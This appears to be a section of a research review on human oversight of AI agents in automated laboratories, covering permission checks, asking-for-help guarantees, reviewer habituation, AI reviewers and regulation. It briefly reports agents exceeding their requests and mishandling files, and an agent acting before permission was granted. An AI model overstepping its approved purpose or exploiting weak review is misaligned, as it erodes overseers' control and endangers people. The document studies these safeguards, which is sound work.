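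People can also set limits in advance and have software check every step against them. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a laboratory system that simulates each run before the robots start. The system rejects plans that would overfill a container, shake it too fast, make the machinery collide or combine chemicals known to react dangerously. A program can apply such limits consistently to 36,000 recipes, but it will miss any hazard that the people who wrote the limits did not think of.

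Developers of AI agents are starting to combine these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), several large platforms now let people change a proposed action instead of only approving or rejecting it. Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to a person. This saves a lot of time, but it works only if the software can identify those actions.

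### An agent that works within approved limits

Liu and colleagues describe in detail an agent that measured chemical samples within limits set in advance, a design they call "authorization-bounded". The chemists wanted to know which of six oxidising treatments, each at four strengths, would turn a simple chemical into the most dye. They mixed the 24 reactions and four controls by hand in the wells of a plate. The agent then chose which wells to measure and interpreted the results.

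The agent can read the project's records, search the literature, analyse data and draft plans without permission. Before the agent can run a series of measurements, a researcher must approve the goal, wells, measuring method, amount of sample and maximum number of measurements. The researcher must also turn on a switch that lets the agent act, and can turn the switch off at any time. Within the approved limits, the agent can then choose wells, repeat failed measurements and end the series without asking again. It cannot approve its own plan, open other people's projects, delete records or edit the log of its actions.

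Several programs check each request. One compares it with the approved limits, and another confirms that the sample exists and belongs to the researcher's project. A third, running on the computer that controls the instrument, checks that the measuring method is on an approved list and that nobody else is using the instrument. The software logs every request and its result in order so people can review them later.

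During the main series of measurements, the agent made 465 requests to its software tools, and the checks refused or delayed 12 of them. Only one of the 12 involved missing permission: the agent tried to start a measurement before the researcher had turned on the switch, and after the refusal it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 had practical causes, such as a full queue or a well that was already queued. The checks worked in routine use, but this is little evidence that they would stop an agent trying to get round them. They also covered only the use of the instrument, so they could not have recognised a dangerous reaction. Nobody tested the emergency stop.

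The researcher eventually had the agent measure every well, so Liu and colleagues tested its choices by replaying the stored results. In each replay, the agent saw the result for a well only after choosing it. It typically reached the best well at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. It found the best well in every replay that allowed eight or more measurements, whereas eight random choices would include that well only 29% of the time. But random choice is easy to beat, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the agent with better methods or with a chemist.

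The limit also seemed to affect how the agent searched. In the one replay that allowed 28 measurements, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at the 21st measurement. A tight limit may therefore make an agent choose more carefully, as well as restricting what it can do.

### When an agent can ask less often

An agent could also decide when to consult a person, as Cohen and colleagues' Mentee does. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) examines when this is safe. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent should avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, almost as reliably as the mentor, while asking less and less often.

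The agent never finds out how risky its actions were, so it has to learn from the mentor's answers alone. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

extra risk ≤ L × distance between the two situations

Here L is a fixed number. For example, if a chemist would add ten millilitres of acid to a flask at 20 degrees, doing the same at 21 degrees should be only slightly more dangerous. The assumption gives little protection if one extra degree could cause an explosion, because L would then have to be very large.

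Even with this assumption, an agent that asks ever more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Suppose it makes a million decisions, spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, and the right choice in one kind says nothing about the right choice in another. It asks about 1,000 kinds and guesses between two actions in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. If each mistake carries an average risk of one in 40,000, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is

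(1 − 1/40,000)^450,000 ≈ 1 in 77,000

although the mentor would have avoided it with certainty.

The result is much better if the mentor follows a pattern that the agent can learn, such as "heat the flask only if the pressure is below a certain level". Plaut and colleagues describe an agent that usually follows its best guess about the mentor's pattern and occasionally asks for help at random to improve that guess. It also asks whenever the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Its occasional mistakes therefore happen only in situations close to familiar ones, where they add little risk. As the run gets longer, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero. The proof also requires that the set of possible patterns is simple enough to learn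 and, for some patterns, that nobody chooses the situations to make the agent fail.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the guarantee to agents that also have to earn reward. The number of questions grows roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of measurements needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions if one measurement is enough, but about 534,000 if it takes ten. They say the method is not ready for practical use. It also requires the agent to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which no one knows how to do in general.

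As with Mentee, the guarantee is only as good as the mentor. The mentor must also be available whenever the agent asks, answer before the agent acts, and follow the same policy throughout.

These conditions suit routine work better than research. An agent that measures similar samples every day will soon have seen most of the situations it meets, but one that looks for new reactions keeps creating unfamiliar ones. It should therefore keep asking a chemist, who may never have seen anything like them either.

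### Approval by habit

Real reviewers may also become more lenient as they get used to a system. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed computer code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. They also wrote 22% fewer comments per review. Over the same months, approvals of code by human programmers in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

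The AI agents may have improved during those months, which would make more approvals reasonable, and Yu and colleagues did not directly measure code quality. But comments fell mainly among the reviewers whose approvals rose most, which suggests that at least some of them were checking less carefully.

Interviews with programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support this explanation. People may keep approving an agent's requests because they are tired or have a deadline, not because they trust it more. This matters if a laboratory gives an agent more freedom whenever reviewers make few corrections. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) warns that few corrections may be a sign that the reviewers are complacent rather than that the agent is competent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that review can weaken long before a failure reveals it.

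Careful reviewers also need to see what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A laboratory request such as "run protocol 12 on plate 7" would also name a procedure without showing its effects. A more useful request would list the chemicals, the amounts, the expected products and anything people could not undo.

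*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests moving reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and re-examining old decisions. It also says that reviewers should not benefit from the proposals they approve. Laboratories could borrow another method from airports, where screening software occasionally shows security staff a fake image of a weapon. If a laboratory slipped 20 unsafe proposals into a month's work and its reviewers caught 12, it would know before an accident happened that they were missing many unsafe proposals.

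### Proposals that reviewers cannot judge

A reviewer may not understand why a proposed experiment would be informative. For example, an AI system might choose to test a strange mixture because hundreds of earlier results together suggest that two theories predict different outcomes for it. People can still check some of this reasoning by asking the system to state each theory's prediction before the experiment, then comparing the predictions with the result. If the experiment turns out to be useless, the laboratory has lost only some time and materials.

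A reviewer who doesn't understand a proposal can therefore be lenient about its scientific value, but not about its safety. Judging safety still depends partly on knowing the experiment's purpose, because without that a reviewer can't tell whether a smaller or safer experiment would do.

A series of steps that are each harmless is harder to judge. Suppose an agent repeatedly asks to double the size of a reaction that gives off heat, and each batch goes well. After ten doublings, the batch is 1,024 times as large. If the flask has kept the same shape, the surface through which heat escapes is only about 100 times as large, so the mixture could overheat and explode. A reviewer who compares each batch only with the previous one may never see a reason to refuse. The reviewer should also compare each batch with the first and ask how large the last one will be. Scientist AI's harm filter would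 need a limit on total risk for the same reason.

Danger can also come from combining parts that are harmless on their own. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) describes safety in automated laboratories as depending on how software, equipment, materials, people and procedures interact. For example, one team might approve a solvent and another a hot plate without either knowing that the agent plans to use them together. If several companies split the work, perhaps nobody will see the whole plan.

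Permission limits alone do not stop an agent from doing more than it was asked to do. Programmers in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that exceeded their requests while working only in folders the programmers had opened to them. A laboratory agent could similarly run dozens of unnecessary reactions with chemicals it was allowed to use. Reviewers need to approve a purpose as well as a list of permitted actions, and afterwards compare what the agent did with that purpose.

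### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could do some of the checking. *ChemTriage* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 102 plans for making chemicals, with three versions of each of 34 published methods. In one example, all three versions called for 120.5 millilitres of a solution. In the first, the laboratory's records showed that the solution was strong enough, so the reviewer should approve the plan. In the second, the records did not give the strength, so the reviewer should ask a person. In the third, the solution was so weak that the reaction would get only 42% of what it needed, so the reviewer should reject the plan.

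GPT-5.6 Sol, working alone, referred 81% of the sound plans and 85% of those with a missing fact to a person, so its referrals were almost no help in identifying which plans needed a person's help. A committee of specialised AI agents approved about half of the sound plans, but also many with missing facts. In one case, the agent in charge of the committee recommended rejection, but the software that combined the agents' opinions approved the plan. The software ignored any objection that was not linked to a record in the required way, and approved the plan because no other objections remained.

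Zhang and colleagues' own system, ChemTriage, lists each requirement beside the evidence for it. If it finds that a plan fails a main requirement, no later stage can overturn that finding. It gave the right answer about 71% of the time and cost about 16 cents per plan. But it held back 21 of 34 sound plans and approved 6 of 66 that it should have stopped. At those rates, using it to review 36,000 sound plans would cost less than $6,000 but leave about 22,000 for people to review, which would take roughly 1,850 hours at five minutes each.

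A second AI reviewer may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. ChemTriage and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ChemTriage uses for some of its checks, gave the same wrong answer on 18 of the 19 plans that both got wrong. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that agreement among agents built on the same model may be weak evidence. Törnberg recommends reviewers from different organisations and, where possible, different model families, who record their judgements before seeing one another's.

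Tests of laboratory safety also show why an AI reviewer should have to find hazards without hints. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024) found in *LabSafety Bench* that no model they tested identified more than 70% of the hazards in realistic scenarios, although several did much better on multiple-choice questions. More than 30% of the graduate researchers they surveyed at one university had moderate or high trust in such models' suggestions.

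*LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on photographs of laboratory benches, sinks and fume hoods. GPT-5.2 scored 76.4 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 92.0 for people. When it had to find the hazards and plan a safe response itself, it scored 53.7, compared with 87.3 for people. Today's leading models are more capable than any in these two tests, so the scores are out of date. *onepot-Bench 0* (Boiko, 2026), a more recent test of 13 models, found them generally good at basic questions about molecules but much worse at predicting real reactions. The models' willingness to help with risky requests also changed with how the request represented the molecule, which should not affect a reviewer's verdict.

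Automated experiments may run while people are asleep. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, reports that A-Lab now works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher and runs through the night. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out, the robots stop and a graduate student gets a message. Stopping and messaging someone is a sensible way to handle breakdowns, but it would not alert anyone to a dangerous experiment that ran smoothly.

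### Laws and committees

Most laws on experiments apply to the people and organisations that carry them out, so a laboratory must still follow them when an AI system proposes the experiment. Whether a law covers an experiment depends on the kind of experiment and often on who pays for it.

In the United States, an institution that receives money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA must have a biosafety committee. The committee needs at least five members, including two from outside the institution. It oversees all such work there, whoever pays for it. The institution and the scientist in charge are responsible for following the rules. A private company without this funding may not have to follow them, whereas European Union law on genetically modified microorganisms applies to companies too. NIH began overhauling its biosafety rules in 2025.

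These committees do not review ordinary chemistry. American employers must instead write a laboratory safety plan that specifies when workers need approval before starting a procedure. This is another limit set in advance, and where the employer sets it determines which procedures need approval.

An AI system can also order DNA from a company. Many suppliers compare each order with the genes of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A 2024 US framework told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that did this, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 an executive order called for a replacement within 90 days, but the government missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules that December. Screening one order at a time can miss a customer who divides a dangerous sequence among several suppliers. If an agent orders through a university's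 account, the supplier may see only a trusted customer, so the university has to control what the agent buys.

Remote laboratories, which run experiments that customers order over the internet, have mostly set their own rules for checking customers, though laws on dangerous pathogens and chemicals apply to them. A laboratory that checks only the name on the account may not know whether a person or a program chose the experiment, or whether another laboratory is doing the next step.

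US rules require an ethics committee to review most federally funded research on people. Separate rules require review of drug trials even if a company pays for them, and make the company and the doctors responsible. Many privately funded experiments on a company's own users fall outside both sets of rules. In 2012 Facebook changed what nearly 700,000 people saw in their news feeds to find out whether this affected their emotions. As a private company, it did not have to follow the federal rules. An AI agent that tests different prices or messages on a company's customers could run thousands of such experiments without a committee reviewing any of them.

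The EU's AI Act regulates the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, but it exempts systems and models that developers build and put into service only for scientific research. It also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in "real-world conditions", which the Act defines as outside a laboratory or simulation. On a literal reading, a test in a robotic chemistry laboratory might be exempt even though it uses real chemicals. A company that sells a general-purpose model still has duties under the Act, but a university that builds its own agent purely for research may have none. Laws on chemicals, genetic modification and medical trials still apply to the experiments.

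Törnberg argues that identifiable people or organisations must be responsible for what agents do, with records of the agents' actions and the models behind them to support this. A laboratory could meet this standard by recording which system proposed each experiment, what information the system had and who approved the experiment. Without those records, an inspector who found a dangerous sample might learn which laboratory made it but not how the experiment came to be approved.
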